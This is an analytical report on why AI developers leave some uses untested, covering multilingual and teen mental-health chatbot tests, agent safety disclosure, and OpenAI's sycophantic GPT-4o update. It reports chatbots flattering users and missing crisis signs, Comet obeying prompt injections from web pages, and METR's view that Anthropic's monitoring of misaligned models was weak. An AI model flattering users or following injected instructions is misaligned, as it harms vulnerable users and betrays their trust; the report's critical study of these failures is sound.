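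*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models in July 2026 with harmful requests in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Scores range from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal of every request). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 overall, but only because a filter blocked every request before it reached the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.91 in English and 0.89 across all four languages, while Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 on both measures. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three languages. Two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher outside English.

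For widely spoken languages, the gap ranges from nothing to substantial, depending on the developer. Since models of similar ability differ so much, a large gap in Spanish or Japanese is hard to attribute to the language. A perfect score obtained by filtering is more ambiguous, because the test contained no harmless requests and a filter that blocked too much would also score 1.00. A filter also has to work in each language, and safeguards have failed most often in languages other than Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. *AIR-BENCH Live* therefore cannot show whether someone who writes in Khmer or Twi gets the same protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both top-scoring models.

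### Companion and general chatbots

Comparing different products for the same user raises a separate problem, because the companies also differ. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 companion chatbots with ten general assistants. A researcher held 75 conversations while posing as a teenager in three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

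| Rating | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully appropriate | 83% | 22% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |
| Highest rating for empathy | 93% | 42% |

The three conversations with each chatbot are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of conversations, but the differences are too large to be due mainly to chance.

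Companion chatbots did worse than general assistants, even on empathy, which their customers presumably want. Emotional conversation is the main product of companion chatbots but a small share of general assistants' use, so companies simply neglecting whatever lies outside their core business would not explain the result. Common Sense Media's assessment *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* similarly found that apps built for therapy were frequently no safer than ChatGPT or Gemini, although those that involved licensed professionals did better.

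Size is one likely reason. The median companion site in the study by Brewster and colleagues had 1.8 million visits a month, compared with 152 million for general assistants, so a companion firm must spread the cost of clinicians and tests over far fewer users. It may also use a weaker model. The task may be harder for a chatbot that plays a character, such as a boyfriend, because it has to step out of the role to recommend a crisis line. The study cannot separate these explanations because size, model and role all varied together.

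Even a narrower version of the "new use" explanation is a poor excuse for the companion services. Nine of the 15 set a minimum age of 18, so those firms may never have planned for a 14-year-old in crisis, even though companionship is their business. But only five of the 15 had any process for checking age, and asking for a date of birth counted as one. Chatbot companies had also already faced lawsuits over young users. Only seven of the companion services had a published policy on self-harm, whereas all ten general assistants did. A missing policy is a clearer sign of neglect than a poor conversation, because writing one doesn't require a better model or much money.

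### Short and long conversations

Researchers from Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 conditions for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). They used accounts with teenage protections where the company offered them. All four had improved at responding to a single explicit statement about suicide or self-harm, usually expressing concern and naming a crisis line. They often missed the warning signs in longer conversations, where symptoms emerged gradually.

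One pair of conversations with ChatGPT illustrates the difference. When a tester wrote plainly about cutting, ChatGPT named two crisis services and urged the user to tell an adult. In a longer conversation, a tester mentioned scratching as a way of coping and later asked how to hide scars from a swimming team, and ChatGPT recommended pharmacy products.

Common Sense Media concludes that companies have concentrated on suicide prevention and trained their models on obvious statements. This fits the tendency of measured work to crowd out unmeasured work, since a single explicit message is easy to write as a test and to score. But the report gives no failure rates for short and long conversations, and the longer conversations were also less explicit, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of explicitness. A human reader might overlook a hint about scratching too, so some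 of the gap must come from the difficulty of the task.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation, because the chatbots performed differently on similar conversations. Claude was better than the others at connecting scattered symptoms, and was harder to distract once it had identified a possible problem. Meta AI suggested to one tester that vomiting after meals could be a sign of disordered eating, then dropped the subject when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Because it had already identified the warning sign, it needed better follow-up rather than more knowledge.

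Chatbots do not reliably recognize even more direct signs. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which a chatbot gave harmful content to a fictional 13-year-old 44% of the time. The review also confirms that answers to explicit statements have improved, which suggests that companies can make progress on a problem when they work on it.

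### Before and after ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and settings for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports a test of more than 4,000 prompts, about half run before the launch and half after. The testers used the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts in both rounds, so the task did not become harder.

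Psychiatrists decided in advance that answers to 201 of the mental health prompts should include a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answers to those prompts included various kinds of help on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Help in the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| A hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
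| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A crisis hotline, all topics | 33% | 23% |
| A crisis hotline, suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| A crisis hotline, depression | 63% | 3% |
| A crisis hotline, substance use | 4% | 58% |

ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play both before and after the launch, and it generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The clinicians considered much of its advice sound, and some of it better than before. But it used urgent language less often when answering the crisis prompts, and when a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it still told the tester they did not have to stop.

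The share of answers to crisis prompts that contained a question also fell, from nearly all before the launch to 13% afterwards. Before the launch, these questions were often checks on whether the teenager was in immediate danger. In its 2025 assessment, Common Sense Media had criticised chatbots for ending answers with questions that kept teenagers talking. If OpenAI removed questions for that reason, it removed useful ones too, while invitations to continue the conversation remained. Answers were also about half as long, which left less room for questions and telephone numbers.

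A lack of ability probably doesn't explain the decline in hotline referrals for depression, because ChatGPT had named a hotline in most of its answers to the same prompts weeks earlier. Something in the product or the model must have changed. The test cannot show that teen mode was responsible, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the meantime, and it released GPT-6 Astra in September. Common Sense Media acknowledges this problem and that it did not measure how closely its raters agreed.

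The tests of age prediction show an even clearer failure to use available information. OpenAI says it may use signals such as conversation topics to identify teenagers who register as adults. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, discussing middle school and puberty. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13, yet the accounts never switched to the teen version. The signals continued for a week, which gave OpenAI more evidence than a single statement. The company may have good reason not to act on one statement alone, because adults sometimes joke or write on behalf of a child.

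ChatGPT also interrupted an escalating conversation about hearing voices with a prompt for the tester to pick the better of two answers. If a company trains on such choices, its training data could include ones made by people in the middle of a crisis.

### The dispute over parental alerts

OpenAI sends an alert to a linked parent account when its systems detect a high-risk situation. To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. The wider test, which lasted weeks, produced four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour.

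Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, so a teenager's first disclosure may go unreported. OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and updated its help page to say so. According to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the testers had not waited long enough. The testers replied that several of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert.

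The reply weakens OpenAI's objection but does not fully answer it, because the testers did not say how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark, or by how much. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories and had also been linked for a long time, so either could explain the difference. Testers could settle this by linking new accounts, leaving them unused for a day and then making the same disclosures.

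A missing alert is also not always a mistake. One of the four fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting such a parent could put a child in danger. False alarms are another problem, and a product with more than a billion weekly users would produce more of them. Still, Common Sense Media reports that some mental health apps for teenagers called a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure, so a faster response is possible, at least on a smaller scale.

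Tom Siegel, who directs the institute that ran the test, said in IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* that OpenAI had launched the product hastily. One fact supporting this is that alerts about eating disorders, which OpenAI had announced in August, did not start until 10 September. The delay is evidence of poor timing, but it does not show how much OpenAI spent or whether more money would have prevented the other failures.

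The overall rating of "unacceptable" is less informative than the individual results. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a 95% threshold for detecting clear crisis disclosures, and a severe harm that occurs often enough determines the rating regardless of strengths elsewhere. ChatGPT was below 95% both before and after the launch, so the rating cannot show whether the new version is safer. A strict threshold is reasonable when a single miss could be fatal, but parents also need to know how the alternatives compare.

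The testers have financial ties to the companies they assess. Common Sense Media (2026) lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the institute's funders, and it joined OpenAI in January 2026 to support a California ballot measure on child safety. The ties do not all favour one side, since both OpenAI's foundation and one of OpenAI's main competitors contribute. Common Sense Media says funders have no influence over its results, but publishing the transcripts and the age of each account link would do more to resolve doubts.

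### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could learn more from a safety gap by measuring understanding and protection separately. They would ask the model in one conversation what a request means and whether it is dangerous, then make the request in another. The table illustrates this with invented figures, on the assumption that a model protects the user only if it recognises the danger.

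| | English | Another language | Other language with English-level recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the danger | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| Protects the user once it does | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Overall protection | 97% | 72% | 88% |

Better recognition would close about 16 points of the overall 25-point gap, and closing the other nine would require training the model to act on what it recognises. This division works best for languages. In mental health, recognising mania from several small hints is partly a skill that safety training teaches, so a low recognition score may itself reflect missing safety work.

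Researchers can measure how hard the danger in a conversation is to spot by giving the same conversations to clinicians without telling them what to look for. If the clinicians also miss the danger, a chatbot's failure is little evidence of how much effort its developer made. To separate the effects of length and explicitness, researchers need four versions of each conversation: a clear statement in one message, the same statement after an hour of other talk, several hints in one message, and the same hints spread over an hour. For companion chatbots, researchers could run one model as a plain assistant and as a fictional partner, then repeat this with stronger and weaker models.

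Multilingual tests need prompts written by native speakers as well as translations from English. They also need people to check the automated judge, which may perform worse in some languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in ten languages that included such checks.

The most direct test is for a developer to keep the model's general training fixed, add safety examples or instructions for the setting where safety is weaker, and record how much work this took and how much safety improved. Anthropic came close to this when it compared its model with and without standing instructions. If a change that takes little work closes most of a gap, the developer can't justify leaving the gap open by citing the model's weak ability or the difficulty of the task.

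Even then, whether the company has under-invested depends on how much harm the change would prevent. Suppose that closing the last nine points in the table costs $1 million a year. If users make a million dangerous requests a year in that language, the work protects people in 90,000 more cases, at about $11 each. If they make only 1,000, it protects people in 90 more cases, at about $11,000 each, which may still be worthwhile when the user is suicidal but not when the user wants help with a minor fraud. Outside testers can measure the gap, which is the same size in both situations, and with an open model they can try the repair themselves. But for a commercial chatbot, the number of dangerous requests is in the company's own records.

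## Reviews of what companies publish about safety

A company's records show which uses it has tested and what it found. Outsiders rarely see these records, so several research groups have instead examined system cards, product documentation and research papers, and counted what is missing. These counts measure disclosure well but are weaker evidence of neglect, because companies leave some tests unpublished.

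### Thirty AI agents

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks with limited human involvement, and most agent products are recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 of them, chosen from 95 candidates. All 30 were publicly available, could do many kinds of task, and either attracted many searches or came from a large or prominent developer. Thirteen are enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for office work. Twelve are chat applications with tools, and five operate a browser, a computer or a phone.

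The researchers recorded 45 items of information about each of 30 agents, using only what was public at the end of 2025, and a second person checked every entry. They did not test the agents. Before publication, they gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

Eight of the 45 items concern safety:

- built-in guardrails
- isolation from other systems
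- the kinds of risk tested
- internal test results
- testing by outsiders
- benchmark scores
- rewards for people who report flaws
- known incidents

The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries covering the 30 agents (56%), compared with 17% of entries across all 45 items.

| Type of agent | Safety entries without public information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 69 of 104 | 66% |
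| Browser and computer agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat applications | 42 of 96 | 44% |

The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no available information about outside testing. Developers published capability benchmark scores for nine agents, so they were more willing to report performance than safety.

Four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The lower count may exclude cards written mainly for a model, since the entry for Claude Code cites a section of the Claude Opus 4.5 system card.

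The total of 135 is a crude measure of missing safety information. An empty entry for known incidents may mean that there have been none, and benchmark scores mostly measure ability. The researchers also did not count tests of the underlying model alone, which is sensible because a model's safety results do not always carry over to an agent built on it. But nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish safety tests. An empty entry therefore often means that nobody has published a test of the whole product, although its underlying model has been tested many times.

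The type of agent also explains less than the table suggests. With only five browser agents, the difference between 60% and 66% could easily be chance. Among chat applications, Claude Code had information for all eight items and Manus for only one. The chat group includes the main products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish more than most companies, so its better result may be due to the companies rather than the type of agent.

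### Why business platforms treat safety as compliance

Agents for businesses have the worst safety documentation, the opposite of what one might expect if companies protect established customers first. The most likely reason is that business buyers ask instead for compliance with a recognised standard, such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects its customers' data. All but five of the 30 agents had documented compliance with such a standard. A buyer's legal or purchasing department is sure to ask about compliance, and a vendor can show every customer the same certificate. The certificate does not establish whether an agent will delete the wrong record or obey an instruction hidden in an email.

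Breeze, from the business software company HubSpot, is typical. Customers create agents by filling in templates, and the agents work mostly in the customer's own databases. HubSpot lists its certificates and says that an outside firm tested the system's defences against intruders, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. By default, an agent needs approval before it acts, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and work in the background without approval.

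HubSpot cannot foresee everything its customers will build, and the customers cannot inspect the OpenAI models that Breeze runs on. Staufer and colleagues observe that neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributes. Knowledge is thus divided among the model provider, the downstream firm and the customer, who also has safety work to do.

Leaving safeguards to customers makes sense for rules that differ between businesses, such as which refunds need a manager's approval, but little sense for failures that every customer faces. A platform can test once whether its agents obey hidden instructions, while a thousand customers would each have to repeat the test, and many would not know how. Seven of the 13 platforms describe optional guardrails, which protect only the customers who know they need them, but do not describe isolating the agent from other systems.

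The danger may still be smaller than the missing documents suggest. Enterprise agents tend to have fewer possible actions than browser agents, which limits the damage they can do. A vendor may also show test results to a large buyer in confidence, though a small business that signs up online doesn't get that chance.

### Perplexity Comet

Comet is a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, with an agent that carries out tasks on websites. It is among the most autonomous products in the index. Once a user sends a request, Comet continues until it finishes, and the user cannot easily step in. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying for an order.

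Staufer and colleagues found no safety tests specific to Comet, no testing by outsiders and no description of how Perplexity isolates the agent. Perplexity had published research on preventing prompt injection, but no results showing how well Comet resists it.

Security researchers also reported several weaknesses in Comet itself in 2025. The browser could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, and a specially written link could extract data from services the user had connected to Comet. Perplexity may not have tested for these attacks, may have tested and missed them, or may have known about them and released the product anyway. Users were exposed in each case, but only the first would be a failure to test.

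The weaknesses do not prove that Perplexity was unusually careless. Eight of the 30 agents, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, had known incidents or reported security concerns, and researchers probably spend more time attacking popular products. OpenAI also launched its dots agents with known vulnerabilities, but it had published a description of its tests, which let customers judge the remaining risk. Someone deciding whether to give Comet access to an email account had much less information.

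Comet also affects people who never chose to use it. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent when it visited the company's site. Perplexity maintains that an assistant fetching a page for a user is doing what a human assistant would do. Website owners are not Perplexity's customers, so Comet's effects on them matter to the company mainly when they sue or block access.

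### What company researchers study

Research papers show priorities over a longer period. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation", then used a language model to discard those that were not about safety or reliability, which left 1,178 papers.

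The companies' safety papers dealt mainly with testing, most of it before release, and with alignment, which means training models to behave as people intend. Only four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering, although filters are among the main safeguards in products.

The researchers also searched all the papers for words connected with eight high-risk uses and harms. They divided the credit for each joint paper among its authors' institutions. Counted this way, 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%) matched. The table shows five of the eight areas, with each number also given as a share of that group's papers.

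| Area | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Behaviour, such as sycophancy and persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

The 4% and 6% figures are shares of all research on generative AI, most of which has nothing to do with safety, so they look worse than they are. In the paper's breakdown, about 110 of the matching papers also counted as safety research, which is roughly one in six of the safety papers.

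Keyword searches also miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones. The search terms for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper about chatbots and suicide would match only if its title or abstract used one of them. The terms for behaviour included "addictive" and "persuasive" but none for companionship or emotional reliance. Strauss and colleagues report that no paper covered addiction or people forming relationships with AI, but their search was poorly suited to finding papers on relationships. The term "financial" matches many papers about using AI in finance, and only 18% of the matches in that area were safety research.

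More seriously, the collection leaves out system cards. If OpenAI ran extensive tests on emotional reliance and described them only in a system card, the count would not change. The numbers therefore measure research priorities, and only indirectly the amount of testing.

Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the neglect of deployed products. The first is that evidence of harm can put off customers and help people who sue, so the companies with the best data have the least reason to publish it. The second is that much work on alignment and evaluation grew out of concern about unlikely but catastrophic events, and researchers with this concern look for danger in the model itself rather than in the product around it or the people who use it.

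The paper does not test these explanations against each other, but the table offers some evidence. Relative to their output, companies published twice as much on accuracy as universities did. This fits the commercial explanation, because customers readily notice and complain about invented facts and faulty code. However, universities published no more than companies on sycophancy and persuasion, although they had no product to protect. Concern about extreme risks may have spread to universities, as Strauss and colleagues believe. A simpler possibility is that academics had no access to the conversations they would have needed to study.

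### Reports on social impact

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored how much detail sources give on seven subjects, because a keyword search shows only whether they mention a subject. The subjects are bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The study, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders.

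| Score | What the source contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the subject |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias |
| 2 | Concrete results with little explanation of the method |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the results and put them in context |

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The paper's averages for each type of organisation suggest that the launch reports alone averaged closer to 0.56, which is also the average for companies. The 0.77 figure may include results that developers published later.

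The comparison with outside evaluators is unfair to developers. Reuel and colleagues found the outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject, so a study of bias entered the sample because it covered bias. A developer's launch report was included whether or not it covered the subject, and it scored zero if it didn't. Developers would therefore tend to score lower even if they and the outsiders were equally thorough. The scores also measure how much a source reports, not how good the tests were.

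Changes within one company are more informative. Meta reported in detail on bias in its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Across all developers, the average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The mix of developers changed over that period, but the decline also appears within individual companies. A company that once published such figures knows how to produce them, so a lack of methods cannot explain why it stopped.

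Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers about the reasons behind their reporting. One said that companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they do not want to look bad. Another said that their organisation played down bias in the current political climate. Developers reported in most detail on sensitive content, such as hate speech. Interviewees said this was because it is easier to measure than the other subjects and because corporate customers worry about their reputations. The second reason fits the prediction that large customers steer a company's safety work.

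The study concludes that developers give disclosure low priority unless it helps people adopt the product or a rule requires it. One interviewee went further and said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." This remark is more direct evidence of neglect than any score in the study because it concerns running tests as well as publishing the results, but it comes from one anonymous person in a small sample.

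The study deliberately covers models apart from any particular use, because the right tests for a product depend on its setting. So it can show that developers say more about hate speech than about unequal performance, but not whether they test coding more thoroughly than companionship. Its results apply to new uses only by analogy. If buyers' concerns determine which harms a company reports on, they may also determine which uses it tests.

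### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines published evidence with expert judgement. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, up to 3 June 2026. It also sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each heading, and the institute averaged their grades.

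The table compares some of the grades with the scores from Reuel and colleagues, whose sample ends in 2025.

| Company | Detail on social impact (0–3) | Index grade for information sharing | Overall index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | B− | C |
| Meta | 1.18 | D+ | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | D− | F |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | B− | C |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | B+ | C+ |
| Mistral | 0.32 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.00 | D | F |

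Anthropic comes first in the index but well behind Google and Meta in the study by Reuel and colleagues. That study gave no credit for tests of dangerous capabilities, on which Anthropic publishes a great deal, while the index gives none for reporting on energy use, where Meta did well. A company can be open about one kind of risk and nearly silent about another, so calling it "transparent" without naming the subject means little.

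The index is not much help with new uses. Military work is the only deployment context with its own heading, apart from companies' internal use of their own models. Companionship, mental health and small languages have none. A heading added in 2026 covers serious incidents and companies' responses, so some harm from such uses can affect a grade, but only after it becomes public. The rest of the section on current harms relies largely on standard benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that these benchmarks leave out problems such as AI-associated psychosis and self-harm, and that the section probably understates the extent of harm.

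The grades also depend on the institute's views about what a responsible company should do. One heading records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. These views do not make the evidence wrong, and the institute publishes it for others to check. But for a reader who cares mainly about everyday harm, the individual headings are more useful than the overall grade.

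Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. In its view, businesses that use an open model can add the controls their context requires. Business platforms give a similar reason for leaving safeguards to customers, and both arguments have the same weakness. Customers need to know where the model fails to choose suitable controls, and the developer could tell them all at once. Releasing a model openly does not prevent the developer from doing so. Seven of the eight Meta models that Reuel and colleagues examined were open, and Meta's average was nearly four times Mistral's.

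### What silence reveals

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. An outsider can infer more from a missing result if companies usually publish the tests they run. The table shows the chance that a company tested a certain use when an outsider finds no published result, assuming that half of all companies test that use.

| Share of tests that companies publish | Chance that a silent company tested |
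|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

In the last row, silence is almost worthless as evidence, because the chance was already 50% before anyone looked. Silence is therefore most informative when it comes from companies that usually publish. If OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't mention a use in a long system card, it probably ran no separate test of that use before release. Outsiders learn very little from the silence of a business platform that never publishes safety results.

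Companies have several reasons to keep test results private besides the risk of helping attackers. Results may help competitors, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that Google DeepMind has held back research for this reason. Lawyers may worry that a published weakness will be used in court. These reasons are all stronger when the results are bad, so unpublished results are probably worse on average than published ones.

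Developers could have removed some of the doubt by replying to Staufer and colleagues, but most did not. A firm that had published its tests somewhere obscure could have said so with little effort. xAI answered the institute's previous survey but not the one in 2026. These failures to reply slightly strengthen the case for neglect, but companies ignore researchers' emails for many reasons.

### When outsiders see the private evidence

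Anthropic has let METR examine unpublished evidence behind some of its safety claims. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received a version that included five passages redacted from the public one. METR also used preliminary results from its own unreleased tests. Some of the evidence is therefore private even for a company that publishes a great deal, and outside evaluators hold part of it.

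Unpublished evidence can make a company's safety work look worse. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misaligned* models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had not published, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summed up the review by saying that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

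In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had similarly judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support an earlier claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude models automating research and development. METR also used unpublished material for this review.

A reader of only the public version of the later report would have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring. Companies therefore do not always do more than they publish. But the reviews concern catastrophic risks at one company, and they do not show whether Anthropic's private evidence on companionship or small languages is better or worse than what it publishes.

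A company can also publish detailed safety reports without taking enough care. David Robinson, the lead writer of the GPT-6 Astra system card, resigned from OpenAI and said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson was mostly concerned about ordinary harms rather than human extinction, and he blamed the companies' culture more than any missing rule. He was well placed to know what the safety reports left out. But his general complaint about culture does not identify a use that OpenAI failed to test, and other employees may disagree with it.

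Future reviews could reduce the ambiguity by asking about particular uses and recording whether the company tested each one and published the results, tested it but didn't publish, didn't test it, or didn't reply. Staufer and colleagues distinguish a confirmed absence from a failure to find information, but they received so few replies that they could seldom confirm anything. An evaluator with private access, such as METR, could check a sample of the answers without publishing details that would help attackers. Where a law requires companies to answer, the meaning of a refusal would be clear. For each untested use, reviewers could then ask how many people relied on it and what a test would have cost.

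## Case histories from technology companies

Published documents seldom show why a company left a use untested. The reasons sometimes become public after a failure, because the company explains itself, employees talk to reporters, or a regulator investigates. The most detailed such account concerns an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and gave it fresher data.

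Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the original signals score an honest answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes cuts this lead by 0.12. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.08, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, and training begins to favour it. Testing one change at a time would therefore miss the problem.

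OpenAI then tested the combined update. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Managers had to weigh the good test results against the testers' vague concerns, and they launched the update because users had liked it.

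OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

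OpenAI's remark that personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" a year earlier suggests that it had neglected a new use, but this explains only part of the failure. The update also flattered people who asked about business ideas, and OpenAI already knew that this behaviour was undesirable, since its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found it concerning that the company had released a model so clearly at odds with its own rules. OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

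### Return visits and the version OpenAI restored

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, The New York Times, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Four employees said that users in an A/B test preferred the April version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

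Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the product, and that some colleagues questioned why this mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said OpenAI watches this rate because it shows that people find ChatGPT useful, although flattery can raise it too.

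The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about the sycophancy problem. If they are right, some staff had identified sycophancy by name, even if the formal test results never mentioned it.

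OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. This is the most direct evidence in the case that OpenAI put established uses first, but they do not name a source for this reason. Nobody has published a comparison of how often GG and earlier versions harmed people, so how much harm the decision caused is unknown.

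OpenAI withdrew HH within days because its most vocal users found the flattery absurd. The company took much longer to deal with users who believed the chatbot. In March, Altman had received puzzling emails from users who said ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe, and he asked colleagues to investigate. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. In August, OpenAI released a new default model, GPT-5, that resisted delusions better.

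The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these people might have had a crisis anyway. The reporters could find only cases that someone was willing to describe.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI made several promises after the withdrawal. Later releases show progress on most of them, but the promise to block launches remains hard to check.

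| Promise in spring 2025 | Later development |
|---|---|
| Test more kinds of behaviour before launch | Emotional reliance and mental health emergencies joined the standard tests in October 2025 |
| Improve A/B tests | Tests of GPT-5.1 also estimated how often it gave poor answers in sensitive conversations |
| Publish the known limitations of smaller updates | The report on GPT-5.1 disclosed several declines in safety scores |
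| Let users choose among default personalities | Users had a choice by November 2025 |
| Block a launch over bad behaviour, even if A/B tests look good | GPT-5.1 Instant launched with a slightly lower score on emotional reliance |

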